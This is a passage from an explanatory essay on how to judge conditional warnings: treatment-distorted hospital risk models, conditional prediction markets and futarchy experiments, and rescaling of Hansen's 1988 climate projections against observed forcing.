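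This protects comparisons within a single forecast level. The full record still contains only five of the 50 dire warnings, so an overall error rate can mislead. Feng and colleagues also show that a scorekeeper doesn't always need exchangeability. If the selection distorts the record by the same amount every year, the distortion cancels when he compares one year with the next, so he can tell whether a warner is becoming less reliable without knowing how reliable she was to begin with.

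### Risk models in hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with models that estimate a patient's risk. In 2019 Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that the success of such models would make them look less accurate, because doctors act on the predictions and prevent the predicted harm. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier statement of the underlying idea, a 1987 remark that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

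*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors see a high predicted risk and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. A standard evaluation then counts the prediction as an error, so the models whose predictions lead to the best treatment can appear the least accurate. Acting on a prediction can also make the model look more accurate. If a hospital denies life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, more of them die.

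Heeded warnings can greatly distort a warner's measured record. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated an alert system whose true accuracy never changed. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the system's measured sensitivity (the share of cases it flags) differed from its true value by about 40%, and its measured positive predictive value (the share of alerts that prove right) differed by about 65%.

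The correction counts prevented cases as correct alerts. Suppose a system flags 200 patients, 20 of them fall ill, and extra treatment prevents another 30 cases. The share of alerts that were right is then 50 in 200, or 25%, instead of 10%. In the simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones, but the method needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. The system's record on unflagged patients needs no such correction as long as doctors respond only to alerts, because the system then doesn't affect what happens to those patients.

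A study of 193,885 Californians shows how hard it is to separate treatment from error in real records. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) checked two formulas that predict the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and coronary death. Among people the older formula rated at 10% or more, the average predicted risk was 16.8%, but only 8.0% had an event. The event rate was 13.3% among those who never took statins, which lower cholesterol, and 6.0% among those who did.

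Patients and doctors chose who took statins, and anyone who had a heart attack before getting a prescription counted as untreated, which inflates the 13.3%. The results therefore don't establish that the formula was roughly right and that statins explain the gap between its predictions and the outcomes.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, propose a more careful method. They pick a treatment policy, such as "no transplant", and follow each patient until the patient departs from it. They weight each patient still following the policy by the inverse of that patient's probability of having followed it so far, given how the patient's health has changed. This estimates how well the predictions would have performed if everyone had followed the policy.

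They applied this to data on 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver between 2014 and 2019. Their model put the average three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list at 54.1% without a transplant. Many of the patients did get transplants, but the weighted outcomes came to 0.98 times the predicted risk, so the conditional warning was about right on average. For patients who received a liver, the model predicted a risk of 11.7% and the ratio was 1.06, but the model was barely better than chance at ranking those patients by risk.

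Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations in which the model was correct. Checking it only against people who stayed untreated made its predicted risks look wrong. The critic made the same mistake with the 45 dams. When the researchers deliberately broke the method's assumptions, its estimates became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still closer to the truth than estimates based on untreated people alone.

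Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Boyer and colleagues tested a heart-risk model on data from 4,149 Americans, some of whom later started statins. Its Brier loss on the actual outcomes was 0.069. Three estimates of its loss if nobody had taken statins were 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109, all worse. One likely reason is that statins made heart attacks rarer, and forecasts of rare events tend to have low Brier losses. The three estimates should have agreed, so the researchers took the spread as a sign that at least one of the models used to produce them was wrong.

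Correcting for treatment sometimes makes little difference. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* describes a prostate-cancer model that researchers updated as if no patient had had surgery. In that hypothetical group, the updated model performed only marginally better than the original. The size of the bias depends on how many people receive treatment and how much it helps them.

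Repeated warnings add a complication because the second comes after the first has had some effect. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, consider a patient who starts taking blood-pressure tablets and returns with a reading of 130 instead of 140. A model that uses both the tablets and the lower reading counts the same benefit twice, so its second prediction is too low. One of their remedies is to keep using the untreated reading of 140, which removed the inconsistency between visits when they applied their models to the records of 4 million people in the UK. An inspector who returns to a half-repaired dam also needs to make clear which state of the dam her new estimate describes.

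### The preparedness paradox and the opposite excuse

When people prepare well for a disaster and little harm follows, they may decide that the danger was never serious. People often cite this "preparedness paradox" in arguments about the year 2000 computer problem and Covid-19. Governments did a great deal about acid rain and the ozone hole, but in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talks about either any more and suggested that they had never been worth worrying about.

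The same mistake can enter a statistical model. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Its developers had hoped that low-risk patients could safely stay at home. But the asthma patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, and keeping them at home would probably have killed some of them.

Any warner whose advice people followed can claim that the advice saved them. The claim may be true, but a warner who was wrong can make it too. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations, since apparent inaccuracy alongside high compliance could be a sign of success. However, the same pattern could also appear when doctors consistently follow a bad model.

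To support the claim, a warner needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise and a reason to trust it. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, work out when the gap between predicted and observed harm measures the harm averted. Their example uses synthetic data. A model trained on 750 cancer patients who had standard radiotherapy predicts that 47% of 93 later patients would have had trouble swallowing after the same treatment. Those 93 patients received proton therapy instead, and 25% of them had trouble.

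The gap of 22 percentage points measures the benefit of proton therapy only if several conditions hold. Patients with the same recorded characteristics must face the same risk under the old treatment as before, and doctors must not have chosen the 93 for reasons that affect the outcome but are missing from the model. The model's formula must also be right, the treatments must be well defined, and the earlier data must include patients like the 93. If the model overestimates risk, the same gap could appear with no benefit. Meijerink and colleagues say that these conditions are largely untestable, but that checking the model's predictions in related groups can make the conditions more credible. The 207 patients in their example who still had the standard treatment in the later period would be an obvious group to check.

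The dam inspector could multiply the 55 repairs by her own 50% and claim that they prevented 27 or 28 failures. That estimate would be too low, because the owners repaired mostly weak dams, and the true expected number is 45 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 38. But a second inspector could make the same claim if he gave the same 50% warning about 100 good dams, each with a 1% chance of failing, and persuaded 55 owners to make repairs. The expected number of failures prevented would then be only 55 × 0.01 = 0.55.

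The repaired dams don't help distinguish the two inspectors. An owner's decision to repair may be some evidence of danger if it drew on what he had seen himself, but not if he was only reacting to the warning. The ignored warnings are a biased sample, but they are much more informative because about 12 of the first inspector's 45 unrepaired dams should fail, and probably none of the second's. If every owner had made the repairs, the two inspectors would have the same record.

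## Can a conditional prediction market price a warning that never comes due?

Traders can price a warning the day someone issues it, whether or not its condition ever occurs. But the price reflects the evidential probability, and traders have less reason to get it right as the condition becomes less likely.

### The contract

Suppose a geologist warns that if a company reopens an old mine, the ground under the village above it will probably give way within five years. A conditional prediction market turns the warning into one of de Finetti's called-off bets, with tickets that anyone can buy or sell. A trader might pay 60 cents for a ticket on "subsidence if the mine reopens". She gets her money back if the mine stays closed. If it reopens, she gets $1 when the ground gives way and nothing if it holds.

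Traders expect to gain by buying if they put the risk after reopening above 60%, and by selling if they put it lower, so the price should settle near their combined estimate of P(C|X). A second market sells tickets on "subsidence if the mine stays closed" and refunds them if it reopens. If those tickets cost 10 cents, the difference between the two prices could easily be read as meaning that reopening the mine would add 50 percentage points to the risk.

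In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a real example from 2022, in which people bet internet points instead of money. The market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other markets on the same site implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. On the simple reading, a no-fly zone would have more than tripled the risk.

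### Why the difference may not be the effect

The no-fly zone might have been that dangerous, since NATO and Russian planes could have clashed. But Dynomight points out that the prices could have been the same even if the zone itself had made no difference. Nobody knew how aggressive NATO's leaders were, so declaring a zone would have shown that they were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might also have sent tanks. Other bloggers had made the same objection since at least 2015.

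With a warning, the error often runs the other way, because people may meet the condition only after learning that it is safe, as the dam owners did. Suppose the rock around the mine is equally likely to be bad or good. Reopening the mine would cause subsidence with a probability of 95% in bad rock and 25% in good rock, so the geologist's causal probability is 60%. The regulator now orders a survey that is right nine times in ten, and will let the mine reopen only if the survey finds good rock. A reopened mine would then be in bad rock only one time in ten, and the ticket is worth

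0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.32.

The price falls to 32 cents as soon as the regulator announces this policy, before anyone has drilled a hole. Reopening the mine that day would still carry a 60% risk, but the apparent effect of reopening shrinks from 50 percentage points to 22.

Careful timing removes only some of these errors. If the bet is on whether the mine reopens next month and whether the ground subsides later, the subsidence can't cause the reopening, but the quality of the rock can still influence both.

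### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to advise on decisions in 1999, and later named a system of government based on them "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and markets would determine which policies were most likely to achieve them. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that conditional prices can be biased, but says the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would allow trading by people with access to the decision makers' information, and announce the timing of each decision just before it is made, so that traders at that point needn't worry about later information.

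This works for the mine if the regulator publishes the survey and traders set a new price before the decision. The ticket would then be worth 32 cents after a good report and 88 cents after a bad one. Each price reflects the causal probability given what everyone knows by then, and the two prices average 60 cents.

Dynomight answered with two coin examples, which Hanson quotes and analyses. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. When trading ends, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per ticket on that coin if it lands heads, and refund the tickets on the other coin. In the first example, the organisers reveal whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails 24 hours before trading ends.

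Coin A is the better bet beforehand, but a ticket on coin B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the ticket will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it and buyers will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, and traders bid B far above A, but the prices were right by the time trading closed. Hanson's advice covers this case, because anyone who waited for the last information would have chosen correctly.

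The second example removes the safe moment at the end. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they settle the market immediately, and if it is 2, they reveal coin B's nature. Otherwise, nothing happens. Settlement and revelation are equally likely to come first. If traders price B above A, a buyer who pays q for a ticket on B breaks even when

½(0.59 − q) + ½ × 0.59(1 − q) = 0,

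which gives a price of about 74 cents. If the market settles that day, the organisers flip the worse coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but it could be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its ticket would still be worth 62 cents and would beat coin A.

Hanson agrees that acting on these prices would be a mistake. He would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options.

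His reply seems right for a company board that can set the exact time of a decision and share what it knows. Dynomight's objection holds when the decision could come at any time or the decision makers know things they won't disclose, as is the case with most warnings. NATO, for example, was not going to publish its leaders' thinking and then schedule a vote so that a market could work. People also want to know how seriously to take a warning months or years before anyone has to decide.

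Even with good timing, the market for the mine may not reach the correct price. After a bad survey that price is 88 cents, but everyone then knows that the mine will stay closed and every ticket will be refunded, so nobody can make money by correcting the price.

### Why choosing the best price invites lies

So far the traders have been honest, and the difficulty has been interpreting their prices. But traders may have a reason to lie if a decision maker always follows the prices.

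Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast chance of finishing a project on time. The markets put developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B, the market on A is void, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and she gets paid for improving A's forecast. Under the Brier score, her expected reward is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The manager has then hired the worse developer, and her lie about B is never scored because the market on B is void.

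A different scoring formula can't fix this. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every available action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the regulator is certain to keep the mine closed, and two experts disagree only about what would happen if it reopened. Both would expect the same payment from any given report, because their disagreement is about something that will never happen. So no formula can give each of them a stronger reason to report her own belief than to report the other's.

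The fix is to choose the action by lottery, giving every action a known, positive chance, and to divide each score by the chance the chosen action had (inverse-probability weighting). Each action's chance then cancels out of the forecaster's expected score, so she gains nothing by influencing the decision. The lottery can still favour the action with the best price.

Suppose the mine has a 1% chance of reopening. A trader who buys a ticket at 60 cents gets a refund 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, her winnings and losses are 100 times larger, so she gains $40 if the ground gives way and loses $60 if it holds. If she puts the risk at 80%, her expected profit is

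0.01 × (0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60) = $0.20,

the same as in an ordinary market where she pays 60 cents for something she thinks is worth 80.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version in which traders get no refunds but can't lose more than they paid. Each winning share pays $1 divided by the probability of the action. With a 1% chance that the mine reopens, a share on subsidence pays $100 if it reopens and the ground gives way. The trader, who thinks subsidence is 80% likely if the mine reopens, values the share at 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = 80 cents, but by her estimate she has a 99.2% chance of losing her whole stake.

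The sponsor who subsidises the market also takes on more risk, because in Chen and colleagues' scheme the sponsor's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing an action approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same problem and tries to avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against a substitute for the missing outcome.

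### Nobody should draw lots for a catastrophe

Lotteries can be reasonable when the options are harmless. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 faces, traders get their money back and the decision maker does whatever seems best, perhaps after looking at the prices. On the last face, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. A research funder could do something similar by collecting 100 proposals for expensive trials, running markets on all of them, funding a random 5%, and using the prices for the rest to choose further trials.

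Randomisation is harder to justify when the condition is something people have warned against. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of killing a million people. If the organisers held a lottery with a 1% chance of selecting it, to give traders a reason to be honest, 6,000 people would die on average. Cutting the chance to one in a million would lower the expected toll to 0.6 deaths, but each share would have to pay $1 million and almost every trader would lose her stake. Traders would also have to believe that the authorities would go through with the action if the lottery selected it. Dynomight recommends randomisation in general but hopes that NATO won't use it to decide on a no-fly zone.

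Cancelling the action at random would be safer, but the price wouldn't measure the action's causal effect, because the mine would still reopen only after a good survey.

Hanson has suggested using situations in which chance already plays a large part. For example, a market on the risk of war under each presidential candidate could count only if the vote was very close, so that the winner was almost random. Dynomight notes that a close election can itself cause trouble, and the prices might reflect that instead of the candidates' policies. Few catastrophic conditions are decided so nearly at random.

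Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder also study a method that asks a single expert to recommend an action instead of predicting the result of each one. That may be enough for someone who only needs to choose, but it doesn't produce a probability to compare with the warning.

All these schemes assume that traders care only about their winnings, but a warner usually also wants to stop X. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows how to pay an expert with a stake in the decision so that the payment, combined with her private interest, acts as a proper score. In his example, a mayor choosing between an indoor and an outdoor venue relies on a weather forecaster whose relative owns the indoor one. The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. If he knows this only roughly, the scheme can limit the resulting dishonesty but not remove it. It would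 be hard to estimate what stopping a catastrophe is worth to the person warning of it, and harder to pay enough to outweigh it.

Refunds make this worse. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that trades in a void market have no financial consequences, so manipulation can turn out to be free. Suppose an opponent of the mine spends $1 million pushing the subsidence price from 30 to 70 cents. If the higher price leads the regulator to keep the mine closed, she gets the $1 million back. A supporter who pushes the price down, so that the mine reopens, loses money if the ground subsides. A refundable market therefore penalises successful false reassurance more than a successful false alarm.

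### Money tied up for a refund

An honest trader has little reason to bet on what will happen if an unlikely condition occurs. Suppose X has a 2% chance of occurring over five years, and tickets on C if X cost 50 cents. A trader who puts P(C|X) at 80% expects to make 30 cents a ticket if X occurs, but only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 cents overall. If she had put the 50 cents in a savings account at 4%, she would have earned almost 11 cents. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, X would need about a 36% chance of occurring for the ticket to match the account. The price could stay at 50 cents for years even if every informed trader thought it should be 80.

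Refunds also keep traders from withdrawing their profits before the decision is made. Bolton Bailey, the blogger who ran the coin experiment, gives an example in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025). A trader buys 100 tickets on a good outcome under option A for €50 and sells them for €75 when the price rises. If the decision maker then chooses option B, the market has to reverse every trade on A, which cancels his €25 profit.

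Bailey would replace the two refundable markets with a single market in four kinds of share. For a warning, they would pay $1 if:

- X occurs and C follows
- X occurs and C doesn't follow
- X doesn't occur but C happens anyway
- neither X nor C occurs

One of the four shares always pays, so no trades have to be reversed. The conditional probability is the price of the first share divided by the combined price of the first two. If they cost 1 cent each, P(C|X) is 50%. A trader who wants the old refund can get it by also buying shares that pay if X doesn't occur. In Bailey's example, the trader could take out his €75 and keep a claim that pays €25 if A is chosen. If market prices implied a 40% chance of A, he could sell that claim for €10 immediately.

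This design makes it much cheaper to bet on an unlikely warning. The trader who believes that X has a 2% chance and C an 80% chance given X thinks the first share is worth 1.6 cents. If she buys it for 1 cent, her expected gain is 60% of her stake, compared with 1.2% on the refundable ticket. But she also has to bet on X. If X's chance is really 1%, the share is worth only 0.8 cents and she has overpaid, even if she was right that C has an 80% chance given X.

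The conditional probability also becomes very sensitive to small price movements. The correct prices for this trader would be 1.6 and 0.4 cents, which give 80%. If the market rounded them to whole cents, they would be 2 and 0, which give 100%. Bailey worries there may be little money for trading shares in an option people don't expect. One reader of his proposal argued that it would at least deter manipulators, because they would no longer get their money back. But the deterrent is weak, because a manipulator can recreate the refund with the other shares. The new design also doesn't settle the causal question, because dividing one price by another still gives the evidential probability.

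Neither kind of contract can price extinction. If X leads to extinction, nobody will be left to collect $1, and if it doesn't, the buyer loses her stake. A self-interested trader would therefore pay nothing for the ticket, whatever she believes about the danger. She would sell it for a few cents, because she would never have to pay out while she was alive. The same problem affects smaller catastrophes. If a trader puts P(C|X) at 80% but thinks there is only an even chance that the exchange would survive C and pay her, the ticket is worth 40 cents to her.

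Exchanges have little commercial reason to work on these problems. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, lists whether AI will be misaligned as one of the important questions for markets. It notes that such questions are often conditional, distant or hard to resolve, while exchanges make their money from sports betting.

Ordinary markets can sometimes price the effect of a condition that has just occurred. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, the forecast chance of a US recession in 2026 rose from about 25% to about 35% when the Strait of Hormuz closed during that year's Iran war. The rise is some evidence of the closure's effect, although it understates that effect if traders had already partly expected the closure. This evidence comes too late to help anyone decide whether to heed a warning and avoid the condition.

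### Markets that make real decisions

Most working examples of futarchy come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), cryptocurrency projects whose members control shared funds through software. MetaDAO, a platform launched in November 2023, runs conditional markets for them. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a contributor proposes cutting a DAO's payments to users by 70%. Traders price the DAO's token in two markets, one that counts if the proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the token is worth at least 3% more in the first market than in the second.

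Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 of these decisions across nine DAOs by early 2025. Since May 2024, people had made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million in total, or about $219 each. Polymarket, a large ordinary prediction market, handled about 370 times as much, $835 million, in February 2025 alone. To deepen its markets, MetaDAO now moves part of the money from a token's regular trading pool into the decision markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Galaxy, which invests in cryptocurrency, reports in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* that decision markets controlled $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026, though that figure doesn't measure how much was traded.

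These figures show that people will trade in conditional markets and act on the results, but not whether the decisions were good, because the market on the rejected option is always void. MetaDAO's traders also have an easier task than anyone pricing a warning. They value a token they can sell as soon as the vote is over, and the odds between the options are seldom as lopsided as those of a condition with a 2% chance of occurring. Blockworks also reports that any three of six keyholders can overrule the markets by removing or canceling a proposal.

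*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer could exploit the bias that Hanson and Dynomight argued over. In its example, a marketing campaign costs a DAO $600,000. The campaign has a 20% chance of including a promotion with a major exchange, which would make it worth $1.2 million, and otherwise it is worth $100,000. On average the DAO would lose $280,000. But if the news about the promotion comes out during trading, the campaign will tend to pass only when the news is good, so traders price it as though the news will be good. The proposer can choose the timing to make this happen, so a careful organiser can't always avoid Hanson's order of events.

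The same post describes a proposer who turns a warning into a threat. A firm asks for a $500,000 grant to renew services worth $100,000 and signals that it will withdraw its support if the DAO refuses. The threat cuts the token's price in the "fail" market from 1.00 to 0.965. The price in the "pass" market is 0.99, so the grant clears a 2% threshold. Both prices are accurate, because refusing the grant would do more harm than approving it. A conditional price is the same whether the person giving the warning foresees the harm or intends to cause it.

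Optimism, another cryptocurrency organisation, compared futarchy with a committee in 2025. Its markets and its Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22 to receive grants. The aim was to increase the money deposited in the projects on Optimism's network over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

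The markets' picks attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's, but two of the five picks were the same, and most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. Traders expected the markets' five picks to gain about $239 million, roughly $200 million too much. Their highest forecast was $59 million for a project called Rocket Pool, which gained nothing. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated forecasts and that some people traded to influence the grants. A commenter from the council's side objected that the council was a poor comparison because it had been given little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

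A project can also grow for reasons other than the grant. Traders were asked how much each project would gain "if they receive 100K OP" (OP is Optimism's token). Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* therefore treats the effect of the grants as a separate question and studies it with a regression discontinuity design, which compares projects just above the cutoff with those just below. With only 22 projects, few can be near the cutoff.

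Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) describes a small experiment with real money in spring 2026. In it, 113 people traded on the ratings that Clément Lesaege, the chief technology officer of the crypto company Kleros, would give to 16 films if he watched them. He then watched five: the three with the highest prices, one drawn at random from the rest, and one he picked himself.

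| Film | How it was chosen | Market forecast | His rating | Forecast minus rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | High price | 71 | 27 | +44 |
| *Alien* | High price | 70 | 23 | +47 |
| *Bacurau* | High price | 67 | 30 | +37 |
| *Judge Dredd* | At random | 54 | 37 | +17 |
| *Demolition Man* | By him | 61 | 76 | −15 |

The forecasts were furthest off for the films selected by price. The highest of 16 forecasts tends to be too high, and Lesaege's own choice probably reflected something he knew about his taste that the traders didn't. Kleros adds that his ratings are percentiles among films he has rated, and that he is more likely to have rated films he liked, which would have made all the forecasts too high. One random film isn't enough to separate these explanations. If the pattern holds for warnings, an authority that always chooses the project with the lowest forecast of harm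 will tend to choose projects whose danger the traders have underestimated.

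## Can a warning be tested by what happened under other conditions?

A warning can often be tested under other conditions if someone knows how the harm depends on the condition it specified. Suppose the dam's owner repairs nothing but keeps the reservoir low, and the dam stands. A strict scorekeeper would leave the inspector's warning unscored because she had assumed a full reservoir. An engineer might still learn something by measuring the seepage at the lower level and comparing it with what her theory implies for that level. He could also examine the few weeks when the reservoir was nearly full, rerun her calculation with the true water levels, or look at similar dams whose owners let the reservoirs fill.

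People have tried all of these methods on real warnings about the climate, Covid-19 and computers. Each method must assume what would have stayed the same under the warner's conditions, and critics usually attack that assumption.

### Rescaling Hansen's climate scenarios

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% sure that greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) presented a climate model's projections under three scenarios. Emissions grew exponentially in scenario A and more slowly in scenario B. In scenario C, drastic cuts stopped greenhouse gases from building up after 2000. The paper described A as eventually "on the high side of reality" and B as perhaps the most plausible of the three.

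None of the scenarios matched what happened. Carbon dioxide rose about as fast as in A and B, but methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) rose more slowly. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs. The climate responds to the combined push from these gases and other causes. Scientists call this push forcing and measure it in watts per square metre.

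The carbon dioxide figures below come from *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), by the economist Ross McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy, two critics of the projections. The forcing and the trends to 2017 come from *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who defends the projections. The latest trends come from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026.

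| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in 2017 (parts per million) | 410 | 403 | 368 | 407 |
| Growth in forcing, compared with the best estimate | almost double | 20–30% too high | about 40% too low | |
| Warming per decade, 1984–2017 (°C) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Warming per decade since 1984, latest update (°C) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

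The climatologist Patrick Michaels, an early critic, said in congressional testimony published by the Cato Institute in 1998 that the model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997. Ground stations had recorded 0.11°C, and he called the forecast "an astounding failure". The 0.45°C came from scenario A, and Schmidt complains that Michaels erased the other two scenarios from the graph. The comparison wouldn't count under a called-off score, because scenario A's condition had not occurred. But Hansen had made the mistake easier to make by calling scenario A "business as usual".

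Schmidt's own comparison uses scenario B and adjusts for the difference in forcing. He reasons that if B's forcing grew 20–30% too much, its warming should be reduced by about the same proportion. That gives 0.20–0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed trend.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, turned this correction into a general test, with Schmidt as one of the four authors. They collected 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, and calculated for each

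implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. A model that warms by 0.5°C while its forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre has an implied response of 1.85°C. Hausfather and colleagues did the same calculation for the real world. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the modelled and observed responses included zero.

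Before the correction, 10 of the 17 projections had the right rate of warming by this standard. After it, 14 had the right response to forcing, because five more projections passed, including Hansen's A and B, and one that had passed now failed. That projection, from 1970, had predicted the temperature rise almost perfectly. *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Schmidt, 2019) explains that it had made the climate too sensitive and the forcing too small, and the two errors cancelled. This result counts in the method's favour, because a correction that only excused forecasters' errors would never make a forecaster look worse.

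The headline figure of 14 is still a little generous, because uncertainty about the real forcing widens the interval and makes it easier for a projection to pass. That uncertainty comes mainly from aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the climate). Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

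Their figures show that scenario B warmed about 54% more than the real world from 1988 to 2017, while its forcing grew about 27% faster. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, compared with 54% before the correction. The remaining excess is within the uncertainty, but it fits Schmidt's remark that a somewhat less sensitive model would have matched better.

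### Objections to the correction

McKitrick and Christy reject the correction. They argue that a climate model has to convert amounts of gas into forcing, so if it gets the forcing wrong, the error should not be corrected afterwards. They are right that the correction can miss some errors. If a model overestimated the forcing from a given amount of methane, its forcing and its warming would both be too high, and the ratio between them could still look right. But they accept that scenario B assumed too much methane and too many CFCs, and Hausfather and colleagues trace much of the overshoot to those amounts. The amounts were inputs to the model, so errors in them belong to the warning's condition.

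McKitrick and Christy also point out that scenario C came closest to the observed trend, even though in that scenario greenhouse gases stopped rising after 2000 and in reality they did not. They suggest that the gases may have had very little effect on the climate after the 1990s. A more ordinary explanation is that two errors offset each other. Scenario C had about 40% too little forcing, and the model warmed too much for the forcing it had. In the latest figures, scenario C is also no longer the closest, as the observed trend is 0.06°C below scenario B and 0.08°C above scenario C.

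Michaels made a different objection in his reply, *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It’s Cracked up to Be*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Hausfather and colleagues had corrected for CFCs and methane, which helped Hansen, but Michaels said the model had also exaggerated the cooling from sulphate aerosols by a factor of three. When he corrected for that as well, scenario B came out hotter than scenario A.

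His principle is right, because anyone who corrects only the errors that count against a warning can make almost any warning look accurate. It is less clear that it applies here. Schmidt's account of the model's inputs lists the greenhouse gases and, apart from them, mainly volcanoes. Hausfather and colleagues divided by the total forcing from human causes rather than adjusting gas by gas, and their estimate of the real total includes aerosols.

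The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. accepted that nobody could have forecast emissions. In a 2008 comment that he reposted under Schmidt's 2019 article, he argued that scenarios A and B had hardly differed up to 2007, so observed warming could fairly be compared with either, and that the world had warmed less than both projected. Hausfather and colleagues' figures support him on the temperatures, but they also show that forcing grew faster in A and B than in reality, which his comparison leaves out.

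### Why scenario C breaks the method

Rescaling assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. Hausfather and colleagues expect this to hold when forcing changes slowly and steadily, as it did in most of the projections, but in scenario C forcing rose until 2000 and then stayed roughly level.

The oceans take decades to adjust to a change in forcing, so the planet keeps warming after the forcing stops rising. Suppose a model's forcing rises by 0.5 watts per square metre and the model warms by 0.25°C. Its implied response is 3.7 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 1.85°C. If the forcing then stays level and the model warms by another 0.1°C as the oceans adjust, the implied response rises to 3.7 × 0.35 / 0.5 = 2.59°C, although nothing about the model has changed.

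That is roughly what happened to scenario C, whose skill score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction. The same model scored 0.79 under scenario B and 0.81 under scenario A, up from 0.38 for A. In scenario A the error probably goes the other way, because forcing that rises very fast leaves the oceans further behind and lowers the implied response. Some of A's improvement may therefore come from the method.

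So the correction is least reliable when the actual conditions differed most from those in the warning, which is also when a scorekeeper would most like to use it. If the warning's condition was nearly met, the scorekeeper can rescale the warning with some confidence.

The method also tests only the last step of the argument, which is how the temperature responds. Politicians wanted to know what would happen if people kept burning fuel, and that also depends on how much of the gas stays in the air and how strongly it acts. Hausfather (2025), in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, defends the narrower test by arguing that even a physically perfect model would be wrong if someone gave it the wrong emissions.

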